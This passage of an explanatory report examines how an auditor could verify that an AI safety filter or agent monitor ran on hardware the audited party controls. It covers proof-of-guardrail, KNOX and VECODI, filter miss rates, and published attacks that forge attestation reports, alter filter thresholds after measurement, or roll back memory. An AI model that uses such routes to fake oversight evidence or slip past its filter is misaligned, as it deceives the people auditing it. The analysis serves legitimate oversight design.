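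For agents, the filter has to examine actions as well as words. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system for regulators who want to observe an agent before its release. For each user request, the system lists the tool calls and operating-system calls that the job should need, along with the applicable regulations. Before each action, a monitor inside the TEE compares it with the list, blocks it if it doesn't match, and records the action and the verdict for regulators to check. On an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100, producing the attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

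Much of that comparison is mechanical. For example, if the user asked for a summary of product reviews and the agent tries to send an email, the monitor can stop it without any judgement. But KNOX uses a language model to decide whether an action complies with privacy law, and that model can be wrong. Microsoft instead recommends a rule-following program, which would also limit how often an action can happen and supply passwords only for approved actions. Microsoft concedes that a permitted action can still be unsafe, and asks for independent approval where the consequences are serious or irreversible.

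Complete mediation also applies only to the copy of the model inside the scheme. "Open-weight models" covers the case of the lawyer who has another copy on a laptop.

### Proof of execution

An auditor might want evidence that the filter really ran on a particular occasion. Proof of execution provides it by extending attestation from the identity of a program to one completed run. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, describe the general procedure:

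1. The verifier sends a random challenge and names the program to run, perhaps with an input.
2. The device runs the program while trusted hardware or software watches, and stops if anything interferes.
3. If the program finishes, the trusted part signs a statement covering the challenge, the program, its proper starting point, the input and the output.
4. The verifier accepts the output only if the signature and all these details check out.

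An ordinary attestation report is just as valid if the program loads and then does nothing, whereas a proof of execution can exist only if the program finished.

VECODI implements this on a cheap microcontroller, the sort of chip found in sensors and appliances. Arm's TrustZone-M divides the chip into a small secure world and an ordinary one. The whole AI model could not fit in the secure world, because the test model took up 76 kilobytes and the secure world had 64. Running the model there would also add a lot of code to the trusted computing base.

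Kiri and colleagues instead run the model in ordinary memory and use the secure world to guard it. Before a run, the secure world checks the program against a stored hash and turns off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor. The program then reads its sensor, runs the model and returns control. The secure world takes the memory back and signs the result with a key that ordinary software can't read. If the device restarts during the run, it produces no proof. The trusted code is 1,523 lines long, but would have been 34,865 lines if the model's software had gone into the secure world.

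The protection increased the time needed to classify one image by 0.07%, from 1,160.93 to 1,161.76 milliseconds. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the classification time, though a device that signs its results for any other reason would spend that time anyway. The device blocked the researchers' attempts to read protected memory, replay an old request and exceed the permitted number of runs.

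These results don't transfer easily to a language model's filter. A small filter has around 600 million parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would be nearly 8,000 times the size of VECODI's model. A sensor can ignore interrupts for a second, but a workstation that did so for every answer would keep freezing, though Kiri and colleagues suggest an extension that would tolerate interrupts. Their analysis also excludes side-channel attacks, deliberately induced hardware faults and invasive changes to the chip, all of which a device's owner has plenty of time to attempt. It also assumes that the model's provider writes a correct program. If the program has a flaw, the secure world stays safe but the result might not be genuine.

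The verifier doesn't need to see the camera's image, because the program collects it internally and the proof leaves it out. Similarly, an auditor could check that a filter ran without reading the client's document, which would suit the law firm well. But the auditor would know only that the filter approved something. To connect the approval to a particular answer, the signed statement has to include at least a hash of that answer, as the one in proof-of-guardrail does.

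A proof also applies only to its own run. If the auditor receives 400 valid proofs, the filter ran at least 400 times, but the model might have produced 500 answers. Complete mediation is supposed to prevent answers from bypassing the filter. The section "Whether a log read late is complete" covers what happens if someone withholds part of the record.

### What proof-of-guardrail cost

Jin and colleagues tested the idea on a system much closer to the law firm's. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. Their TEE was Amazon's Nitro Enclave. They tried two filters: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims. As noted in "What would have to be verified, and against whom", the checks detected every simulated change to the filter's code, the signed document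 and the answer.

The TEE made everything slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's answer in the content-safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's answer in the factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the signed document took a further 98 milliseconds, and checking it took five. Individual times varied widely, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Someone chatting with an agent would probably tolerate these delays. They would be more likely to complain about the fact check, which takes 16 seconds without any TEE.

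The price rose much more steeply than the delay. A small ordinary server that could run the agent costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month if left on. The one with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, which is 18.5 times as much. It cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold its entire operating system and software in memory, which requires a larger machine. The extra $130 a month would hardly matter to a law firm that already needs an expensive workstation for its language model, but it might matter to the developer of a free chatbot.

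Neither set of figures shows how much delay the law firm would face, because the enclave didn't run Llama Guard 3 or the language model. Jin and colleagues attribute the reported delay to encryption and to relaying network traffic out of the enclave. A filter inside the workstation would avoid some of that traffic, but the protected area would need enough memory and computing power to run the filter model.

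The agent also ran on Telegram, a messaging app, where users could ask for proof during a conversation. One user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advised against it and offered a signed document. This version of the system signed a hash of the answer but not of the question. That omission hardly matters for a long answer that mentions the $20,000, but the document for a short answer such as "Yes, that's safe" would still verify if the answer were paired with a different question.

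### How much the filters miss

In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe items (a recall of 0.54). The items came from ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. At that rate, even an intact, attested filter that ran every time would miss about 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and an accurate log would record all 46 as approved. Of the items Llama Guard 3 flagged, 59% were unsafe (a precision of 0.59).

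That precision would probably be much lower in a law office. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe test items, and the published rates imply that more than a fifth of all the test items were unsafe. Suppose the lawyers make 1,000 requests in a month and 20 are unsafe. At the same rates, the filter would catch about 11 of the 20, miss nine, and wrongly flag about 108 harmless requests. Roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false, which would give the lawyers a strong incentive to switch the filter off.

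Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe material through. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests filters on finance, medicine and law, and reports how much harmful material each catches when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of safe items. At that limit, Llama Guard 3 caught 36.9% of harmful requests and 37.2% of harmful answers on legal material.

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and the version in these tests has 8 billion parameters, which is a lot for a phone to run alongside another model. Newer filters are smaller and better. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of filters, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents another of that size. In *GLiGuard* (2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues present a filter with 0.3 billion parameters. It classifies the whole text in one pass instead of generating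 a verdict word by word, so it responds up to 17 times faster than the larger filters they compared it with. Developers usually compare filters by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100, and is low if either is low. The three groups used different tests, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Small filter | Average F1 on requests | Another filter on the same tests |
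|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 88.1 | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion: 79.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 billion | 80.8 | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion, strict mode: 79.3 |
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | 87.7 | Llama Guard 4, 12 billion: 82.5 |

Qwen3Guard's score of 88.1 is a little high because it uses whichever of the filter's two modes did better on each test, while a law firm has to choose one. Strict mode blocks a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe, and loose mode allows it. Averaging the published scores for either mode alone gives about 84.7, which is still well above Llama Guard 3. On ToxicChat, the small Qwen3Guard scored 77.7 in loose mode and 65.1 in strict mode, compared with 53.8 for Llama Guard 3. But in *YuFeng-XGuard*'s tests on requests, switching the same filter from strict to loose lowered its average from 79.3 to 61.0. The mode setting can matter more than the choice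 of filter, so the measurement has to include it.

An average can also hide which kind of mistake a filter makes. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 filters on requests to step-by-step reasoning models and on the models' reasoning and answers. Llama Guard 3 and 4 were among the filters that rarely flagged safe content but missed a lot of unsafe content, while Google's ShieldGemma filters did the opposite. An auditor worried about harmful answers would probably rank these filters differently from a lawyer using the model to finish a brief.

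Filters trained on conversations can fail badly on agents, which may cause harm through a series of actions that are each ordinary on their own. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that on one set of agent records, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged no safe cases as unsafe but caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe ones. The test used the filter's default decision rule, and the filter may have been poorly calibrated for the task rather than unable to detect the danger. Either way, anyone using its default settings would have had almost no protection in such cases.

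Specialised filters do better. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, trained a compact one for agents that operate a phone's apps. A phone can give the filter only a short context, so the filter keeps a running record of what the user authorised and what the agent has done, and checks each proposed action against that record. In a test of 110 tasks, it reduced the number of fully successful attacks from 13 to three. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, so the filter didn't improve safety by blocking everything. These are small numbers from a single benchmark, but they suggest that a phone can get useful filtering without sending every screen to a remote server.

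All these scores come from fixed test sets. Someone who can keep rewording a request until the filter accepts it will get more through than the scores imply, and on a locally run system that person may have a private copy of the filter and unlimited attempts.

### A proof of filtering is not a proof of safety

Jin and colleagues say that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They worry that a user who sees a valid cryptographic proof will conclude that the answer is safe, when the proof shows only that a filter approved it. Approval by a filter with a recall of 0.54 is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

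Jin and colleagues defend the system by arguing that it rules out a common and much simpler kind of deception. Without a proof, users can't tell whether a developer who claims to use a good filter is running a weakened version or none at all. A proof lets honest developers demonstrate what they run and lets users compare agents by the filters they actually use. Jin and colleagues suggest that users demand proofs for filters that the research community regards as best practice, since most people won't evaluate a filter themselves.

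The law firm's auditor is better placed than most users to act on this. If the evidence shows that the workstation ran Llama Guard 3, the auditor can look up its 37% score on harmful legal answers and insist on a better filter before the next visit. Without that evidence, the firm could name whichever filter had the best published scores, and the auditor would have to trust the firm.

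## Published breaks of trusted hardware

Premise 1 is that the hardware correctly reports which software it loaded. Researchers have made current Intel and AMD server processors report this incorrectly. Most of their attacks require control of the machine's software, and several also require opening the case. The law firm can do both, because it administers the workstation and keeps it in its office.

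A TEE can offer three guarantees about memory. Secrecy means outsiders can't read it, integrity means they can't change it unnoticed, and freshness means the processor reads the latest value written and not an older copy. Attestation adds authenticity, which means a valid report describes the software that is running. In the table, "administrator" means control of the operating system, the hypervisor or the start-up firmware. "Out of scope" means the vendor never promised protection against that kind of attack.

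| Result | Hardware affected | Access assumed | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, August 2018 | Intel SGX | Software only | Secrecy, then authenticity | Microcode update and new attestation keys |
| Plundervolt, December 2019 | Intel SGX | Administrator | Integrity of calculations | Microcode and firmware updates |
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator, usually with physical access | Integrity | Firmware update |
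| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Physical and administrator | Secrecy and integrity | Out of scope |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical and administrator | Secrecy, then authenticity | Out of scope |
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator | Integrity | Firmware update |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory; Nvidia's GPU attestation indirectly | Physical and administrator | Secrecy, then authenticity | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
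| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator | Integrity and authenticity | Firmware update |
| Relay weakness in attested connections, July 2026 | A protocol used with many TEEs | Control of the network and of another machine | The link between a report and a connection | Standards work under way |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical and administrator | Freshness, then integrity and authenticity | None known |
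| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator | Secrecy, integrity and authenticity | Firmware updates, some scheduled for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator | Secrecy | Microcode and firmware updates |

The two oldest attacks needed no physical access. Foreshadow read protected memory by exploiting a flaw in how Intel processors execute instructions ahead of time. Plundervolt used software to alter the processor's voltage, which made protected programs miscalculate.

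### How a leaked key becomes a forged report

The workstation's protected memory may hold signing keys as well as the firm's own documents, so even an auditor who only wants to know whether the filter ran has reason to care if the firm can read it. Anyone with the attestation key can sign a report that contains the approved filter's measurement and the auditor's latest nonce, whatever software is running. The certificate still leads back to the vendor, so the report passes every check.

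Foreshadow obtained an attestation key in 2018. In October 2025, WireTap extracted a signing key from servers with DDR4 memory, the older of two common types, by observing traffic between the processor and the memory. Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. The Hacker News quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came "from fully updated machines in trusted status".

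*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server TEEs encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Someone watching the encrypted memory can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are.

The keys an attacker can extract depend on the processor's brand. Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can take it. AMD's attestation key stays inside its Secure Processor. On AMD machines, TEE.fail instead extracted keys used by programs inside the confidential virtual machine. The law firm's log-signing key would be one of those, so the auditor could receive a genuine attestation report with a forged log.

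AMD's newer chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted version of a virtual machine's memory. It didn't stop TEE.fail, which observed the memory from outside the processor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also succeeded against cryptographic code written so that its timing doesn't depend on the key.

The problem also affects Nvidia's GPUs because they depend on a confidential virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers also used the stolen keys to break GPU attestation, which let them run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

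### Changed and out-of-date memory

According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM lets an attacker read or write protected memory on Intel machines and, on AMD machines, insert a back door into a confidential virtual machine without arousing suspicion. In the law firm's case, someone could start the approved filter, let the hardware measure it, and then change the score above which it blocks an answer, and the measurement would still match.

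Battering RAM also shows that a patch may last less than a year. In December 2024, some of the same researchers published BadRAM, which gave AMD processors false information about the layout of their memory. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD announced firmware updates and recommended memory modules that lock their configuration data. Less than ten months later, Battering RAM got around those updates. The equipment cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work.

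Freshness can fail even when nobody reads or forges data. Suppose the filter has counted 400 checked answers. If the memory returns an older encrypted copy of that count, the count might fall to 350. The old copy still decrypts correctly because the processor encrypted it earlier. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that server TEEs omit the freshness guarantee so that they can protect the large amounts of memory a server uses.

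DDRop exploits that omission by making the processor read old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to take control of a protected virtual machine and to overwrite a launch measurement, so that an attacker-controlled machine could pass as a trusted one. They demonstrated some results, including reading a victim's memory, only in TDX's default mode. The equipment costs less than $200, but the attacker must also control the server's software. The owner of a workstation already has that control.

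A software attack can produce stale data too. AMD's June 2026 bulletin *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor can make the Secure Processor read out-of-date memory, so that a virtual machine's most recent changes are lost.

### False reports with genuine signatures

TEE.fail steals a key that lets the attacker sign false attestation reports, while Mior gets the chip itself to sign them. Mior interferes with SEV-SNP while the processor is starting up, which leaves part of the protection for virtual machines switched off. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers then gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's Secure Processor signed reports describing the harmless one. In separate tests, they read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory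 in all 1,000 attempts.

The team tested one processor based on Zen 5, AMD's recent server design, and thinks the two previous generations may also be affected. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, which is a lot of access for an intruder. But AMD explicitly treats both as untrusted in its threat model, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand the attack.

Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, also interfered with SEV-SNP's start-up. AMD released fixes for RMPocalypse in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Fabricked, made public in April 2026, let a malicious hypervisor pass off an untrusted software image as a trusted one, according to Tom's Hardware. These attacks don't require opening the computer, so a remote IT contractor with sufficient control of the machine could in principle carry them out.

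Asad and colleagues describe a more lasting failure on the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys, which let them forge reports. A firmware update can fix the flaws, but it probably can't protect a secret that someone has already copied, so a cautious auditor would refuse reports from that generation.

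An attacker can also exploit a genuine report by relaying it unaltered. The usual defence, described in "What a remote attestation report proves", ties the report to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented a relay. A client could verify one server and end up encrypting data to another. The affected systems included WhatsApp's Private Processing.

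Sakurai describes a narrower danger. If the attestation report covers the server's certificate, and not merely a random number, an attacker needs that server's private key or the attestation key. Sakurai argues that, barring bugs in the protected software and weak cryptography, stealing either key requires a physical attack. That would reassure a client whose server sits in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help much when the audited party holds the server and so has physical access to it.

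### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of the processor's cache it uses. The attacker doesn't change memory or forge anything. Foreshadow and Skyfall are side-channel attacks, while Mior and Fabricked exploit faulty firmware and DDRop tampers with the hardware. TEE.fail is partly a physical attack and partly a side channel, since the attacker needs physical access to observe the memory but then infers the secrets from patterns in its ciphertext.

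Skyfall recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers, the small stores a processor uses during calculations, including a disk-encryption key in one test. The researchers made the test easier by pausing the virtual machine at the right moment, though they say a real attacker could reach that moment without this help. On Patidar and colleagues' platform, a server releases the disk key only to machines that pass attestation, so an owner who already had the key could open the disk without passing.

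Vendors leave part of the defence against side channels to programmers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host inferred sensitive data from the memory accesses of a confidential virtual machine. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* treats the same techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time algorithms, whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. Programmers have written signing code that way for years, but doing the same for an entire language model would be much more work.

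The auditor, though, only needs the keys to be safe from side channels, not the whole model. A leak of the client's documents would be a disaster for a firm that rents a server, but a firm that owns the machine would only be leaking them to itself.

### Patches and version checks

Vendors can fix many of these flaws by updating firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. The attestation report includes version numbers, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the firm to install the update. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin about Fabricked, lists the minimum version that a verifier should accept for each family of processors. If the firm keeps the old firmware to exploit the flaw, its reports will show the old version and the auditor can reject them. AMD also lets a virtual machine confirm through attestation that the fix is in place for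 a microcode flaw that Google's researchers reported and AMD made public in February 2025.

This defence works against a dishonest owner, but only once a fix exists. AMD released the Fabricked updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025, months before the public announcement. When it published the bulletin in April 2026, one family of embedded processors, which manufacturers build into other equipment, still had no fixed version. Mior became public in November 2026. AMD had dated one part of its fix August 12, but planned to give server makers another part only in December, and the firm would then have to wait for the maker of its server. An auditor visiting in mid-November couldn't reasonably have demanded an update the firm couldn't get.

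A later firmware update doesn't restore confidence in earlier reports. If the workstation ran vulnerable firmware in October, its October reports still carry valid signatures after the flaw becomes known, but the auditor has less reason to believe them because someone could have used the flaw before researchers announced it. Delayed auditing makes this problem worse, because the auditor may be relying on months of old reports.

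New flaws appear often enough that versions need to be checked regularly. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes nine published between February 2025 and April 2026 with SEV in the title, and it lists TEE.fail and some other relevant attacks under different titles. In August 2026, Intel (2026) fixed high-severity flaws in the firmware that runs TDX. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that in November Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities across their products, including critical ones in TDX software, with some fixes still pending or unavailable. The number of disclosures partly reflects how closely researchers examine these products, but a workstation that its owner updates once a year will still spend much of that year running firmware with known flaws.

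### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

Version checks don't help against the physical memory attacks, because a fully updated machine can correctly report the latest version and still be vulnerable. Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw, SecurityWeek reports. AMD announced no mitigations in its response to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

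Neither company denies that the attacks work, but both say they never promised that their products would stop them. Asad and colleagues defend AMD's decision to exclude such attacks. SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company housing a running machine won't physically tamper with it, but that the same company's hypervisor can't be trusted. On that reading, the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to leave physical tampering out of its promise.

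The security writer Bruce Schneier finds the exclusion of physical attacks unconvincing. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors' marketing supports his complaint. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news report from October 2025, observes that chipmakers promote TEEs for edge servers but do not make the exclusion prominent, even though these servers are often in remote places where physical access is a leading danger.

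Asad and colleagues are writing about cloud hosting. In the law firm's case, the same division would require the auditor to trust the party being audited.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD classed the attack as outside its threat model but still released firmware updates, and added a marker to the attestation report that shows whether a machine has them. Firmware updates could help in this case, but they can't replace the memory encryption built into a chip.

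The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. This should only slightly reassure an auditor, because an owner who attacked their own machine would be unlikely to report it, and DDRop describes restoring the memory afterwards so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. Still, a law firm that wants to hide one lawyer's lapse is unlikely to find someone who can do delicate electronics work when it could run another model on a laptop. A company or government with much more to hide might well think the effort worthwhile.

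### Defences that depend on who holds the machine

To counter physical attacks, vendors mainly advise preventing physical access. Intel also suggests a memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors, which it says can provide additional protection. Guarding a data centre helps because these attacks require someone at the machine. But guards employed by the law firm only keep outsiders away from the workstation, so the firm itself could still tamper with it to deceive the auditor.

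TEE Anchor, the system Sakurai proposes, gives a distant verifier evidence that a machine belongs to an organisation with good physical security. It works in two stages:

1. The organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor from data that the vendor has signed, and issues its own certificate for that identifier.
2. The verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the processor's evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

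If an attacker steals an attestation key from a machine at home and uses it to forge a report, the vendor's certificate will tie that key to the home machine's identifier, which won't match any processor the organisation has endorsed. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel's TDX and SGX. It also works with AMD's SEV-SNP and, in emulation, with Arm's equivalent, for which no production hardware was available.

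Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. If the law firm endorsed its own workstation, the certificate would amount to the firm's promise not to tamper with the machine. If the auditor issued the certificate instead, the effect would be much the same as recording the chip's identifier on a visit. The firm could no longer use a key stolen from another chip, but it could still attack the endorsed chip.

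Other endorsement schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let an owner certify its processors, but only those made by Intel. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members can inspect a machine in person and attach radio tags that show tampering, and a majority must approve each addition to the register. Sakurai criticises this as costly compared with TEE Anchor, but the alliance's scheme is closer to what the auditor needs because someone other than the owner checks the machine. Tamper-evident seals would also give the auditor something to examine at each visit, though they help only if the auditor inspects them carefully.

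Stronger memory protection is the only remedy that wouldn't require a trustworthy holder or a visiting inspector. Intel's older SGX for consumer processors had such protection, using encryption that varied with every write. Sakurai says that it resisted this class of attack, but that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's article, the early versions encrypted at most 256 megabytes, while server chips often have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would seriously slow them down. Even GLiGuard, the smallest filter in "Whether the safety filter is complete, always used and effective", would need about 300 megabytes at one byte per parameter, not counting the language model it supervises.

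As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Programmers can instead mix changing values into the data before the processor encrypts it, so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat. TEE.fail recommends software countermeasures of this sort, though they are likely to add substantial overhead. They wouldn't stop DDRop on their own, because an old copy of the data would still decrypt correctly.

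## Phones, PCs and cameras in their owners' hands

The attacks on server processors matter to the law firm because its workstation uses a server processor. Most local models run on phones, laptops and gaming PCs instead, where the trusted hardware does less and the owner has plenty of time to tamper with it. But phone makers, game publishers and a camera company have already relied on attestation in devices that other people own, so there is a public record of what failed and how long the repairs took.

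### What consumer hardware offers

Memory is the tightest limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *AttestLLM* that Arm's TrustZone, the usual TEE in phones, has only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory. The cheap microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues used had far less.

| Device | Trusted hardware | What an outsider can check | Does a language model fit inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap microcontroller | TrustZone-M | Nothing unless the maker adds attestation | No |
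| Android phone | TrustZone, and on some phones a separate security chip | Where the phone keeps a key, which app owns it and how the phone started | Not in TrustZone |
| PC | Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | How the PC started | No, a TPM only holds keys and records |
| Consumer GPU | Nvidia's attestation doesn't cover its consumer Blackwell cards | Nothing through that scheme | No |

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4,000 megabytes even at four bits per parameter, which is more than 100 times a phone's secure memory. A TEE can process a model in pieces, but this is slow. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, producing each token (a word or part of a word) took 5.7 times as long with 4-bit models and 7.3 times as long with 8-bit ones.

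Android can also use a hypervisor to protect a larger area of ordinary memory. Zhang and colleagues set aside 512 megabytes this way on a test device running Android 13. A filter as small as GLiGuard, which takes up about 300 megabytes, might fit there even if the model it supervises didn't.

### AttestLLM

AttestLLM, by Zhang and colleagues, instead leaves the language model in ordinary memory and uses the protected area (the TEE) to check regularly that it's the right model.

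Before selling the phone, the vendor hides a mark in the model. Each layer gets its own secret string of bits. The vendor adjusts the layer's parameters until a secret matrix can recover the string from the activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) produced by a set of secret inputs. A penalty keeps the adjusted parameters close to the originals. Layers with large activations get fewer bits, because changes there are more likely to harm the model's answers. Rounding the parameters to save memory can weaken the mark, so the vendor marks the model both before and after rounding.

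While the phone generates text, the TEE starts a check every 100 tokens:

1. The TEE picks a few layers at random.
2. The phone copies those layers into the protected area.
3. The TEE feeds them the secret inputs and decodes the bits.
4. If every bit matches, the model continues. Otherwise the TEE blocks it and resets the device.

A hypervisor also monitors the memory that holds the model, so nobody can submit the authorised model for checking while running another. If the phone doesn't respond to a check in time, the hypervisor stops the model.

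Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Every layer of the marked models passed the checks and every layer of the unmarked models failed, although 56% to 81% of their bits happened to match. The checks increased the time per token by 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit ones, and energy use by about 7%. The marks lowered average benchmark accuracy by less than 0.2%.

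The checks also detected retraining. When the researchers retrained four of the 32 layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, exactly those four failed. When they retrained the whole model, every layer failed. But the TEE only samples a few layers each time, so it can miss a small change. If someone has altered *t* of a model's *n* layers and the TEE checks *k* of them in each of *r* rounds, the chance of escaping every round is

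P = [C(*n* − *t*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]^*r*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With four altered layers out of 36, and four checked per round, the attacker escapes a single round 61% of the time but escapes ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, only 0.7% of the time. By the same formula, someone who altered just one layer would escape ten rounds about 31% of the time. They would probably be caught within a few long conversations, unless they needed only one short answer.

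AttestLLM is designed to protect the vendor's property from a reseller who loads an unauthorised model onto a phone that the vendor has optimised for its own model. It was not designed to prove that a filter ran, and an authorised model would pass every check with its filter switched off. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the phone's operating system is trustworthy, which is a strong assumption if the owner is the adversary. The procedure ends by resetting the phone rather than producing the signed report that an auditor would need.

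### Android's shared keys

Android phones can already give outsiders signed reports about their software. According to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), an app can have the phone's secure hardware create a key and certify that the key can't leave the hardware, which app owns it, and that the phone started with a genuine operating system. *I-HITL* (2026) describes a separate Google service, Play Integrity, which signs a verdict on whether the phone is a certified model with unmodified system software and recent security patches, and whether the app matches the copy in Google's store.

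If the law firm's lawyers used a phone app with the model and filter built in, the auditor could get fairly good evidence that each phone had the genuine app. That evidence wouldn't cover a model that the app downloaded later. It would also depend on Android's security, because Google concedes that the link between a key and its app is only as secure as the operating system. *I-HITL* has the same limit in its app, which asks a person to approve an AI agent's requests by fingerprint or face. The hardware can confirm that the right person approved something, but it can't confirm what was on the screen.

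Few developers ask for such reports. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of Android apps, found that only 0.98% of the keys the apps created came with an attestation certificate. That was still a big increase from January 2021, when an earlier study found that five of 112,886 apps used key attestation.

The keys that sign the reports have been the weak point. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google during manufacturing. At least 100,000 phones shared each key, so that nobody could use it to track one person. Some manufacturers failed to protect their keys, and copies leaked. A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking these reports, warns in its guide *Leaked Keyboxes* that people can use a leaked key to produce reports that look authentic.

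Google looks for signs of leaked keys and publishes a list of the ones it has revoked. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys usually last between a few days and a couple of weeks, though it treats these reports as anecdotal. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claimed in August that some leaked keys still passed Google's checks, and that Licel spots misused keys two months earlier on average. Licel sells early warnings about leaked keys, so it has an interest in making the problem sound bad. Both accounts could be right, since a key that hundreds of people buy attracts more attention than one that a single owner uses quietly.

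The lasting repair, remote key provisioning, has taken years. Each phone's secure hardware makes its own keys, and Google certifies them over the internet. Nobody has to send secret keys to a factory, and Google can stop certifying a compromised phone. Android 12 introduced the system and Android 15 made it compulsory, but older phones keep their factory keys. Bayton, a reference site on managing Android devices, notes that phones with the new system switched to a new root certificate by April 10, 2026, while many older ones will use the old root indefinitely. Anyone who checks Android reports therefore has to accept both roots or reject honest people with old phones.

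The new certificates currently last 14 days. That works well for a phone that is usually online, but a phone that stayed offline between monthly audits would run out of valid certificates before the auditor arrived.

### Anti-cheat checks on gaming PCs

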